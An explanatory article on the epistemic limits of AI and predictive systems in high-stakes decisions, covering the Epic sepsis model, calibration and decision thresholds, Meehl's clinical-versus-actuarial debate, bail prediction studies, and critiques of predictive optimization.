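# The epistemic limits of AI systems and their use in high-stakes decisions

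## What an AI system can fail to know, and how uncertainty enters a decision

The epistemic limits of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are limits on what its output can establish about a case, such as whether a patient is falling ill or whether a defendant would return to court. They matter most in high-stakes decisions, meaning those whose errors seriously harm someone and are hard to reverse, such as decisions about detention, medical treatment or the use of force. Courts, welfare agencies and hospitals already consult AI systems in such decisions, and some people have proposed using them to choose military targets. People who know the systems well disagree about their proper scope of use, meaning which decisions a system may take or inform, and with how much authority.

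The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) argues that this definition is too coarse. It separates the hazard (the source of the harm) from exposure (who or what the hazard could reach) and vulnerability (how badly it would harm them). A system that rarely makes mistakes can still pose a large risk if it reaches enough people.

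Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, offers a model that computes a sepsis score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 US hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025. When a score passes the hospital's threshold, staff receive an alert and decide whether to take blood cultures and start antibiotics. Suppose one patient's score is 60. Before deciding what to do, a doctor would want to know how the score could be wrong, which depends on how it was produced.

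### How the outputs arise

Epic's alarm is a predictive model, a system that learns from past cases to score how likely an outcome is in a new one. It consists of many small decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the patient's record, such as whether the heart rate is above a certain value, that ends in a number. Training starts with a crude estimate for every past patient, then repeatedly adds a tree that corrects part of the remaining error. The score combines the numbers from all the trees. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained a local copy for the Mass General Brigham hospitals on about 250,000 hospital visits. Its inputs included age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. They note that a score of 60 meant only that the patient ranked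 above one with a score of 50, not that the patient had a 60% risk of sepsis.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the values so that the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text receive higher probabilities, and later rounds favour answers that people or automatic checks rate well. A doctor could paste in a patient's notes, ask for the chance of sepsis and receive the answer "about 15%", which the model generates token by token like any other text. The network's probabilities are for the next token, so the probability it assigns to the word "sepsis" is different from the probability that the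 patient has it. The same process can produce a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as true, because a likely continuation can be inaccurate.

### Five limits

**The available information may not settle the outcome.** Two patients can have identical records at noon, and only one of them may be septic by evening. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about patients who have already had one blood clot. Nobody can be sure which of them will have another, so a decision about any one of them has to rest on data about the group. The remaining error is called irreducible because no method could remove it with the information available at the time. A new blood test adds information, which makes some of that error reducible.

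**The relevant fact may be missing from the training data.** A patient may have a rare immune disorder that suppresses fever, or take a drug that came on the market after the training period. A language model may have had no access to the hospital's own protocol. The system produces an output anyway. A decision tree, for example, gives a number for every patient, even one who resembles nobody in the training set. Unless the developers have built in a way for the system to abstain (decline to answer when its confidence is too low), nothing distinguishes that number from the others.

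**Conditions may have changed.** Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on. It can occur between hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four health systems ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, although each site had tuned the model on its own past patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Shift is not inevitable over short periods. Dutta and colleagues looked for a decline in performance over five and a half months and detected none.

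**The measured outcome may not be the one that matters.** Sepsis can't be observed directly in a database, so researchers identify it by applying a rule to the record, and different rules give different counts. Across the same 198,494 hospital visits, Dutta and colleagues counted sepsis in 2.9% under the definition common in clinical research, 1.2% under a definition derived from US quality reporting and 2.0% under one meant for public health surveillance. The research definition, as Wong and colleagues applied it, requires a suspected infection, which they inferred from a culture and doses of antibiotics. A septic patient whom no doctor suspected of infection is therefore labelled in the data as not having sepsis, and accuracy measured against that label can't reveal the error. Bail data have a similar gap, because courts record new arrests and not new offences.

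**Some failures are too rare to turn up in tests.** If a fault affects one patient in 10,000, a test on 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require roughly 30,000 patients. In a system that scores several million people, the same fault would affect hundreds. General-purpose systems are even harder to test because nobody can list all their uses beforehand. Zanotti and colleagues argue that risk analysis for such systems is often difficult both before and after release.

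### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who has a bent coin but knows nothing about the bend might also say 50%. A thousand tosses would change the estimate for the bent coin a good deal, but not the estimate for the fair one.

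Irreducible error in prediction corresponds to the fair coin, and learning error, which better methods or more data could remove, corresponds to the bent coin. Missing facts and changed conditions produce learning error, and rare failures are learning error that nobody has noticed yet. A faulty measure fits neither category well, because a model can predict the wrong thing very precisely.

The same probability can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. A 50% estimate of sepsis might come from two thousand similar patients, half of whom became septic, or from a calculation for someone unlike any patient on record. The difference affects what to do next. A doctor can often gather more information instead of treating or waiting. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) includes this option by deriving two probability thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment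 below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats at once above the upper one. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's possible effects.

### Calibration

Thresholds of this sort rely on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) defines *c(p)* as the share of cases with output *p* in which the outcome occurred, and a model is calibrated if *c(p) = p* for every value it produces. The table compares two imaginary systems that gave the same probabilities to two similar groups of patients.

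| Stated chance of sepsis | Patients | Septic, system A | Septic, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 | 10 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 5 |

System A is calibrated. System B overstates the risk throughout. For example, of the 200 patients it gave a 15% chance of sepsis, only 10 (5%) became septic. B still puts patients in the right order, because the share of patients who became septic rises with each row.

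A system that gave every patient the hospital's average rate as their risk would be perfectly calibrated but would never help anyone decide whom to treat. Calibration is also a property of groups, so a model can be calibrated over all patients while overstating the risk for the young and understating it for the old.

### From a probability to an action

Let *p* be the chance that the patient is septic, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative), and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake only if the patient is not septic, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the patient is septic, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper course when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

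*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives this derivation and shows that correct decisions can be assumed to have zero cost, because subtracting their costs from the table does not change any choice. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. Otherwise it moves, and it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan adds that costs can also be non-monetary, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness.

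Suppose a missed case of sepsis is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If we score the harms as 9 and 1, the threshold for acting is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. A system outputs 0.15 for a patient whose true chance is 0.05, as system B did in the table, and the staff act. The expected harm from acting is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, while the expected harm from doing nothing is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. The miscalibration has more than doubled the expected harm from the decision.

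*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (Jakaite and Schetinin, 2026) bounds the extra loss from such a mistake by the sum of the two error losses times the distance between the true probability and the threshold, which here gives 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. The loss arises only when the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An estimate of 0.60 for a patient whose true probability is 0.30 is worse than an estimate of 0.15 for one whose true probability is 0.05, but it adds no loss because the staff would have acted either way.

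A hospital can manage without calibrated probabilities if the model ranks patients well. Ling and Sheng describe a method that tries many thresholds on past cases and keeps the one with the lowest total penalty for errors. This method suits a score like Epic's, but the chosen threshold is best only for the penalties and the mix of patients used in the search. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that with a calibrated model, one knows how to move the threshold when either changes.

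Elkan's analysis of base rates shows how much the mix of patients can affect a decision. In Wong and colleagues' study, sepsis occurred in 7.1% of visits at Oregon Health & Science University and 2.2% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Suppose a patient's signs correctly indicate a 20% chance of sepsis in Oregon. If those signs are as common among septic patients in Cleveland as in Oregon, and the same is true for patients without sepsis, they indicate a chance of about 7% in Cleveland. With a threshold of 10%, staff should act in Oregon but not in Cleveland.

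The harms of a missed case and a false alarm are harder to estimate than the formula suggests. Dutta and colleagues cite a 4% increase in mortality for each hour of delay in treating sepsis; *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* cites about 8%. False alarms lead to needless antibiotics and tire the staff, so the fiftieth in a shift may do more harm than the first, but a formula that gives every false alarm the same weight leaves this out. Patients also weigh harms differently. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version of the medical threshold, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as another needs twice the probability of disease before treatment is worthwhile. The hospital's judgment matters too. If it decides that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, rather than nine, the threshold rises to 0.20 and the same patient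 at 0.15 no longer triggers an alert.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science had made a similar point half a century earlier. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observed that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so whoever accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand far more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Carl Hempel later called the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner's argument also applies to the sepsis threshold. 0.10 is the right threshold only for someone who judges a miss to be nine times as bad as a false alarm, and no amount of patient data can establish that ratio.

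One natural reply is that scientists, or a model's developers, should report the probability and let those who use it supply the values. Rudner answered that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. This is not very convincing, since one can report an estimate with its margin of error without settling on an exact value. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but she defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

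In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argues that scientists risk error well before they accept or reject a hypothesis, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, and that the people who later use the findings never see most of those choices. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. In these studies, a stricter standard of statistical significance means fewer false alarms but more missed harms, and only a better experiment reduces both.

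The sepsis alarm involves similar choices. Somebody had to choose a definition of sepsis for the training data, and some definitions count more than twice as many patients as others. Epic also advised discarding scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because those scores varied too much. Following that advice removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, from Wong and colleagues' evaluation. There were reasons for both choices, but they also determine which errors appear in the accuracy figures, and a hospital cannot undo them by later choosing its own threshold carefully.

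There are four views on how far to trust such systems given these difficulties. The first is that institutions should use AI wherever it measurably outperforms the people who would otherwise decide, because human errors harm people too. The second is that some decisions should not rest on prediction, even when it is accurate. The third is that a system should act where its confidence is high and well founded, and pass the remaining cases to a person. The fourth is that the law should allow a system to be used only after testing, with a named person responsible for it and a right of appeal for anyone it affects.

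## The case for using AI wherever it measurably outperforms people

Because every decision-maker is fallible, people who hold the first view count a system's errors against it only when they exceed the errors people would make without it. Suppose a hospital's staff miss 40 of every 100 septic patients, but would miss 30 with the help of an imperfect alarm, with no extra false alarms. Refusing the alarm because it is imperfect would leave ten more of every 100 septic patients without early treatment.

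Philosophers make a similar case about belief, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls the track-record argument. On this argument, if a source reliably does better than you on some question, you will be right most often by adopting its answer, and mixing in your own opinion will only make you less accurate. Philosophers first argued this about human authorities such as doctors. Lange applies the argument to AI systems and rejects it in this strong form. The claim about mixing is its weakest step, because two forecasters who make different mistakes can do better together than either does alone.

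Much of the evidence for the view comes from a dispute in psychology that began before clinics had computers.

### Meehl's question

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician who reads a person's file and forms an impression predicts better than a formula applied to the same file. Such predictions include whether an applicant will do well at law school, whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole, and whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide unless admitted to hospital. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) identifies the conditions under which Meehl thought the question had a clear answer.

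The prediction must have a short list of possible outcomes, such as "reoffends" and "does not reoffend". The clinician and the formula must have the same machine-readable information, so that the comparison concerns only how each combines it. A clinician may still have gathered some of that information, for example by recording observations of a patient's face. Both must be scored over a whole run of cases, and the better predictor is the one with the better average.

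Meehl called a rule actuarial if it relies on how often an outcome followed similar facts in the past, as an insurer's tables do. The predictive models that hospitals and courts now use are actuarial in this sense. An income limit for a tax credit is just as mechanical, but it isn't actuarial because it doesn't predict anything.

Meehl concluded that, within these limits, the formula would never do worse than the clinician. Some readers thought he wanted to abolish clinicians, which he denied in 1957 and again in 1986. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions and hoped formulas would take over part of their other work.

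### Seventy years of comparisons

The earliest comparison Meehl found came from Illinois. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist who worked with the state's parole board in the 1920s, listed 21 facts about each prisoner, including his age, his type of offence and whether he had held a job. Burgess gave one point for each favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

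In his 1928 report, Burgess compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, who had marked each man as likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or uncertain. His rule predicted success on parole for anyone with at least ten points. The table, based on Recht's account, shows how often each prediction proved correct.

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
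|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's rule | 86% | 51% |

The rule was only slightly more accurate than the better psychiatrist at predicting success and no more accurate at predicting violations, but neither psychiatrist matched it on both. It also made a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could set aside the ones they found hard. Still, it predicted violations poorly. About half of the men it marked as likely violators kept to their parole, so a board that refused parole to all of them would have held that half needlessly.

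Meehl's book covered a dozen other studies. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 comparisons from research on health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Recht reports that the formula was clearly better than the clinician in 46% of the comparisons, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in just under 6%. In the analysis least favourable to the formula, it was clearly better in 33%.

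In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed studies comparing mental health practitioners with statistical methods, excluding other mechanical rules. In Recht's summary of their work, statistical methods did better on 52% of the 48 predictions, clinicians did better on 10%, and the two performed comparably on 38%.

Ties are common in both reviews, but they don't count against the view, because a formula that does as well as a clinician gives the same answer to the same facts every time and frees the clinician for other work.

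### Bail in New York

Judges' decisions about bail meet Meehl's conditions unusually well. US police arrest more than 10 million people a year, according to a 2021 presentation by Kleinberg and colleagues. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to make that prediction and compared its choices with those of New York City judges.

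The comparison is difficult because courts see how defendants behave on release only when a judge has released them, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels. The researchers addressed this partly by relying on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, which means that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and court records show what those people went on to do. Researchers can therefore start with the defendants whom lenient judges released, use the algorithm to choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate equals that of the strict judges, and compare the remaining crime with the crime under the strict judges.

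In a simulation, the algorithm cut the study's measure of crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants as the judges did. Alternatively, it cut the number of defendants jailed while awaiting trial by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

Judges may also care about things that the algorithm did not predict. A judge might accept a rise in minor offences in exchange for less violence, or might want to avoid widening racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for both and found that every category of crime fell in their simulation, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities.

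In an earlier version of the study, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) found similar results in national data. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. The results suggested that one reason judges make errors is that they respond to "noise", features of a case that carry no information about risk, as if it were informative.

The bail study is the best evidence for the first view, because it concerns a decision that takes away people's liberty and measures the gains in outcomes that matter to them. But it is a simulation, and real judges would have been free to ignore the algorithm's advice. Both results are also "up to" figures, which give only the top of a range.

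### Why averages favour the formula

Recht thinks Meehl's result should surprise nobody, because statistical rules win almost by definition when performance is judged by averages. His argument uses a standard piece of decision theory from the 1940s.

Let *x* be a person's record, *y* the outcome (1 if the person reoffends, 0 if not) and *p* the prediction. *S(p, y)* can be any penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. A predictor's overall result is its average penalty across all *N* people.

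Now sort the people into groups with identical records. Since the clinician and the formula may use only the record, they have no grounds for treating two members of a group differently, and each group gets a single prediction *p(x)*. If *n(x)* people share the record *x*, and a fraction *q(x)* of them reoffend, the average penalty is the sum over all groups of

(*n(x)* / *N*) × [*q(x)* × *S(p(x)*, 1) + (1 − *q(x)*) × *S(p(x)*, 0)].

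A predictor controls only *p(x)* in this expression. The best choice of *p(x)* for each group minimizes the part in square brackets. Apart from *p(x)*, that part depends only on the penalty and on *q(x)*, the group's rate. So for any penalty, the best prediction is a function of a statistic, *q(x)*. If the penalty is (*p* − *y*)², the commonly used Brier score, the best prediction is exactly *q(x)*.

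If three of ten prisoners with identical records will reoffend, a rule that gives each of them a 30% chance has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Suppose a psychologist instead gives 10% to half of them and 50% to the rest, based on impressions unrelated to who reoffends. The psychologist's predictions also average 30%, but their expected squared error is 0.25. Inconsistency makes predictions less accurate even when there is no overall bias, which is consistent with what Kleinberg and colleagues concluded about noise in judges' decisions.

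Recht calls the game rigged, and coins the term "metrical determinism" for the way a choice of score fixes the best procedure in advance. The proof is less help to any actual system than this suggests, because the rates *q(x)* are known for certain only after the event, and a real formula has to estimate them from earlier people. Few earlier people will closely match a detailed record, while a crude record will group together people with very different prospects. Recht adds that data about people are usually full of gaps, and that predictions become less accurate as populations change. A good clinician may come as close to the true rates as a mediocre formula does, which would explain why nearly half of Grove and colleagues' comparisons were ties.

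Average performance may not be the right measure, because, as Recht points out, people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them than about the average. Supporters of using AI wherever it outperforms people can answer that, before anyone knows who will fall ill, each person has the best chance under the procedure that makes the fewest serious errors. This answer is good when patients face similar risks of error, but much weaker if a new system cuts total errors from 100 to 80 while moving most of the remaining ones onto patients with rare diseases, who were better off under the old system.

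### Group rates and single cases

Clinicians had objected to statistical prediction before Meehl wrote. Gordon Allport, an American psychologist, argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, that person is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and anyone who knew all the causes in his life could say which, barring accidents. His chances depend on the pattern of his own life, not on how often other people reoffend.

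In 1952, the British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied that if patients differ too much for statistics to guide treatment, a doctor's experience cannot guide it either. He argued that doctors choose treatments based on what they have seen happen to earlier patients, whether two or three or twenty.

Meehl agreed with Allport that every case is unique, but his view was closer to Hill's. That seems right, because only someone who knew all the causes could have Allport's certainty, and no parole board knows them all. The 80% describes how well a board can predict when it knows only about the broken home. If the board learns that the young man also has a steady job, it can place him in a narrower group with a different rate, perhaps 40%. A person belongs to as many groups as there are ways to describe him, and a clinician may notice a relevant fact that the formula omits.

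Meehl's own famous example of this is a table showing that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. The table has no entry for broken legs, so its estimate is still 90%, but a sensible person would lower it to nearly zero.

Meehl accepted that clinicians could spot "broken legs", special facts about a case that make a formula's prediction wrong, but he insisted that someone should count how often they were right when they claimed to have found one. Suppose a doctor overrules a yes-or-no formula 100 times, each time citing something special about the patient. If the doctor is right in 70 of those cases, the formula would have been right in only 30, and the hospital should keep listening to the doctor. If the doctor is right in only 40, the hospital would do better to follow the formula. The doctor's judgment should not count for more when the doctor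 feels surer than usual, unless the record shows that those surer judgments are right more often.

It takes time to count enough cases to tell whether a doctor is good at overruling a formula. A doctor who decided by coin toss would still have about a 17% chance of being right at least seven times out of ten, so a few good calls are weak evidence of skill. There are also different kinds of exceptions, and a doctor who is good at spotting drug interactions may not be good at spotting patients who hide their symptoms.

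Lange builds a similar exception into a rule for deferring to AI. Users should defer by default to a system with an established advantage, unless the question lies outside the area where it has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The last condition covers the broken-leg case, but it is rather generous, since a doctor who dislikes an answer can usually think of something the system ignored. Meehl's count would help separate the reasons that deserve weight from the excuses.

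### When the person knows more than the data

Meehl's condition of equal information is often not met at the bedside. A doctor can examine the patient and talk to the family, while a model may have only the laboratory results and a list of diagnoses. This may be one reason comparisons in general medicine favour formulas less than the older reviews do.

Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared models with clinicians in predicting patients' outcomes. They looked at discrimination, the ability to rank patients who will have an outcome above those who won't. It is usually measured as the probability of ranking a pair of such patients correctly, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The median was 0.73 for models and 0.71 for clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 (46.7%) found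 no significant difference, 31 (25%) favoured the model and 35 (28.2%) favoured the clinician.

Models were better calibrated in the four studies that compared calibration. For a hospital that acts when a predicted probability passes a threshold, better calibration can matter more than a small difference in ranking. However, the evidence is poor. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues judged 39 of the 41 studies to be at high risk of bias. The review still gives a hospital reason to demand a comparison with its own doctors before assuming that a model will beat them.

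The measure of performance also matters. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) suggests that diagnostic rules and doctors' judgment differ because they use different thresholds for calling a patient ill. As with the sepsis alarm, which is better then depends on how much worse it is to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm.

The choice of system also matters. US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate a defendant's chance of reoffending. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. A three-point lead over untrained people is a weak argument for using a tool in court.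 But the participants worked from tidy summaries, without the distractions of a hearing, so the experiment can't show that judges would do as well.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, devised a test for whether experts know something that a set of algorithms does not. They look for groups of cases that the algorithms cannot tell apart. Within such a group, every algorithm's predictions have almost no covariance with the outcome, meaning the two do not rise and fall together. If the expert's predictions do vary with the outcome inside the group, the expert is adding information that the algorithms lack. A simple formula that uses the expert's prediction within each group then has a lower squared error than every algorithm in the set. The reduction is at least four times the square of that covariance, less a small allowance for groups whose cases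 are only approximately indistinguishable.

One study compared eight leading algorithms with three radiologists at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Across all the patients, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. All eight algorithms reported a collapse in 148 patients, nearly 30%. The radiologists recognised that some of these 148 had no collapse, and on a standard measure, their readings for this group correlated better with the true diagnosis than any algorithm's did.

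The percentages that Alur and colleagues report correspond to 106 patients in the group with a collapse and 42 without. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42, but missed 17 of the 106 collapses, all of which the algorithms had caught. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as in the sepsis example, the algorithms' 42 false alarms cause 42 units of harm, while the radiologist's 24 false alarms and 17 misses cause 24 + 153 = 177. A hospital with those priorities should not simply let the radiologist overrule the algorithms in this group. But the radiologist's opinion does contain information that the algorithms lack, so the hospital could use it to decide whom to scan again.

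Experts can contribute such information even when they are less accurate overall. In a second task, people looked at photographs of teams who had attempted an escape room and guessed which teams had succeeded. A model that used 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2% of the time, and the best group of people was right 67.3% of the time. But within every group of photographs that the model scored similarly, people's guesses still carried information about which teams had succeeded. Following the track-record argument here would mean discarding the people's guesses and losing that information.

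A supporter of the first view can accept all of this, because they favor whichever arrangement makes the fewest serious errors, and that could be an algorithm that takes account of a radiologist's opinion. In practice, people and machines may not combine as well as the mathematics allows.

### Open-ended decisions

The first view is less useful when a decision has no short list of outcomes. A psychiatrist planning a patient's treatment must work out what is wrong, what the patient wants and what the family can manage, and can revise the plan next month. Nobody can say a system measurably outperforms the psychiatrist without first deciding what to measure. Recht warns that forcing every decision into a form a machine can score narrows what people can do for one another.

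Language models complicate Meehl's boundary. They can process written health records, so machines can now read far more of what a doctor knows than they could in 1954. The models also answer open questions, such as what might explain a set of symptoms and what to do next. To compare those answers with a doctor's, someone has to judge which are good, so the score again depends on human judgment.

Exam questions avoid this difficulty by supplying the relevant facts and having a single correct answer. But finding out which facts are relevant is a large part of a doctor's job, so a model that beats doctors in an exam has not yet met the first view's standard. To meet it, the model would have to be tested on real patients' records as they stood when the decision was due, and do better than the doctors who would otherwise have made the decision.

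## The case for keeping prediction out of some decisions

Some critics would keep a system out of certain decisions even if it outperformed the people it would replace, because acting on a prediction can do less good, or more harm, than its accuracy suggests. An older argument goes further by reserving some tasks for people, no matter how well a machine could do them.

The most detailed criticism of prediction comes from Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*.

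### Predictive optimization

The term "predictive optimization" covers systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, when an institution uses that prediction to make a decision about the same individual.

A college uses predictive optimization if a model predicts each applicant's first-year grades and the college admits those with the highest predictions. Using COMPAS scores in bail hearings is also predictive optimization. Admitting everyone above a certain test score is not, because people wrote that rule without machine learning. A model trained to imitate admissions officers doesn't qualify either, because it copies their judgments instead of predicting a future event. Nor does a model that ranks high schools, because it makes no decision about individuals. A program that looks for a collapsed lung on an X-ray is also excluded, because it describes the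 patient's present condition.

Prediction is appealing partly because it seems to remove politics from policy decisions. An agency that ranks people by a predicted outcome can claim to be following the data, whereas it would have to defend each rule it wrote itself for who gets help.

Wang and colleagues read 387 reports, articles and web pages from academia, industry, governments, non-profits and modelling contests, and found 47 likely examples. They chose eight for close study because the decisions were important and the systems widespread. The eight predict pretrial risk, child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of college, loan repayment, suicide, medical need and life insurance risk. They checked each system against seven objections and found at least some evidence that every objection applied to every system. In more than half of these 56 cases the evidence was partial or circumstantial,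 which they attribute to developers' secrecy and a lack of published research.

### Seven objections

A correct prediction can lead to a useless decision. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving to move to another city, extra tutoring won't keep her.

Developers also have to predict something that appears in their data, and this may differ from what they care about. ImpactPro, made by the health company Optum, helps choose patients for a programme of extra care. As Wang and colleagues explain, the programme is meant for the patients with the greatest medical need, but the model predicts patients' healthcare costs. People who have trouble getting care can be very ill but have low costs because they receive little of it.

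Distribution shift is another objection. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for bail decisions, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the tool's thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

Social outcomes are hard to predict, whatever the method. Dressel and Farid found that a formula using two facts about a defendant predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Developers' accuracy figures can also be too optimistic. Epic claimed that the first version of its sepsis model would score a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't 76% to 83% of the time, but a 2021 study put the figure at 63%.

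The fairness objection rests on the fact that an imperfect calibrated risk score can't give groups equal rates of false alarms when they reoffend at different rates. Suppose that in every racial group, 60% of defendants rated high risk reoffend and 20% of those rated low risk do, so the score is calibrated for each group. In one group of 100 people, 50 are rated high risk. Forty of the 100 reoffend, and 20 of the 60 who don't (33%) were rated high risk. In another group of 100, only 20 are rated high risk. Twenty-eight reoffend, and 8 of the 72 who don't (11%) were rated high risk. People who would not reoffend are three times as likely to be rated high risk if they belong to the first group. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, recalls the best-known case, in which the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that the COMPAS risk score had nearly twice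 the false alarm rate for Black defendants as for white ones.

People need a way to challenge errors, and one that works is expensive to provide. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps a US county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. Researchers found that a glitch had produced wrong scores for some children. The families could not get the scores corrected because they didn't know about the glitch. Explaining every score and hearing every appeal would take up staff time that developers promise their tools will save.

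Finally, people adapt to whatever a model rewards. Some borrowers open store cards they don't need in order to raise their credit scores, which makes them no more able to repay a loan.

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default. The public has accepted these systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and critics usually have to prove that a system does harm. Wang and colleagues propose that developers and the institutions that use their systems should instead have to answer 27 questions, drawn from the seven objections, before deployment. They would need better answers for a government system than for a private one, for a burden such as detention than for an opportunity, and for decisions that people can't avoid by going elsewhere. For example, a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday would have little to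 justify.

The proposal about who should supply the evidence is more convincing than the claim that all these systems share the same flaws. Showing that a system has a flaw does not show how much damage the flaw does. Distribution shift, for instance, could reduce a model's accuracy by a hundredth or by half, and both cases would count the same in the survey.

### Why the people at highest risk may gain least

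The objection about useless decisions is the most fundamental of the seven, because it applies even to a model that predicts accurately. Suppose an employment office has 100 places on a training course and 300 new jobseekers, who fall into three groups of 100.

| Group | Chance of long unemployment without the course | Chance with the course | Cases prevented by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 80% | 76% | 4 |
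| Moderate risk | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Low risk | 10% | 8% | 2 |

An office that gives the places on a course to the people at highest risk prevents four cases of long-term unemployment. If it gives them to the moderate-risk group, it prevents 20. Many people in the high-risk group might be too ill to work, which a course can't change, while most of the low-risk group would have found jobs anyway.

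*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) expresses the distinction in the notation of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Let *Y*(0) be 1 if a person would stay unemployed for a long time without help, and 0 if not. Let *Y*(1) be the same outcome with help, and let *x* be the person's record. An office that ranks people by risk uses the average of *Y*(0) among those with record *x*. To prevent as many cases as possible, it should use the average of *Y*(0) − *Y*(1) among them.

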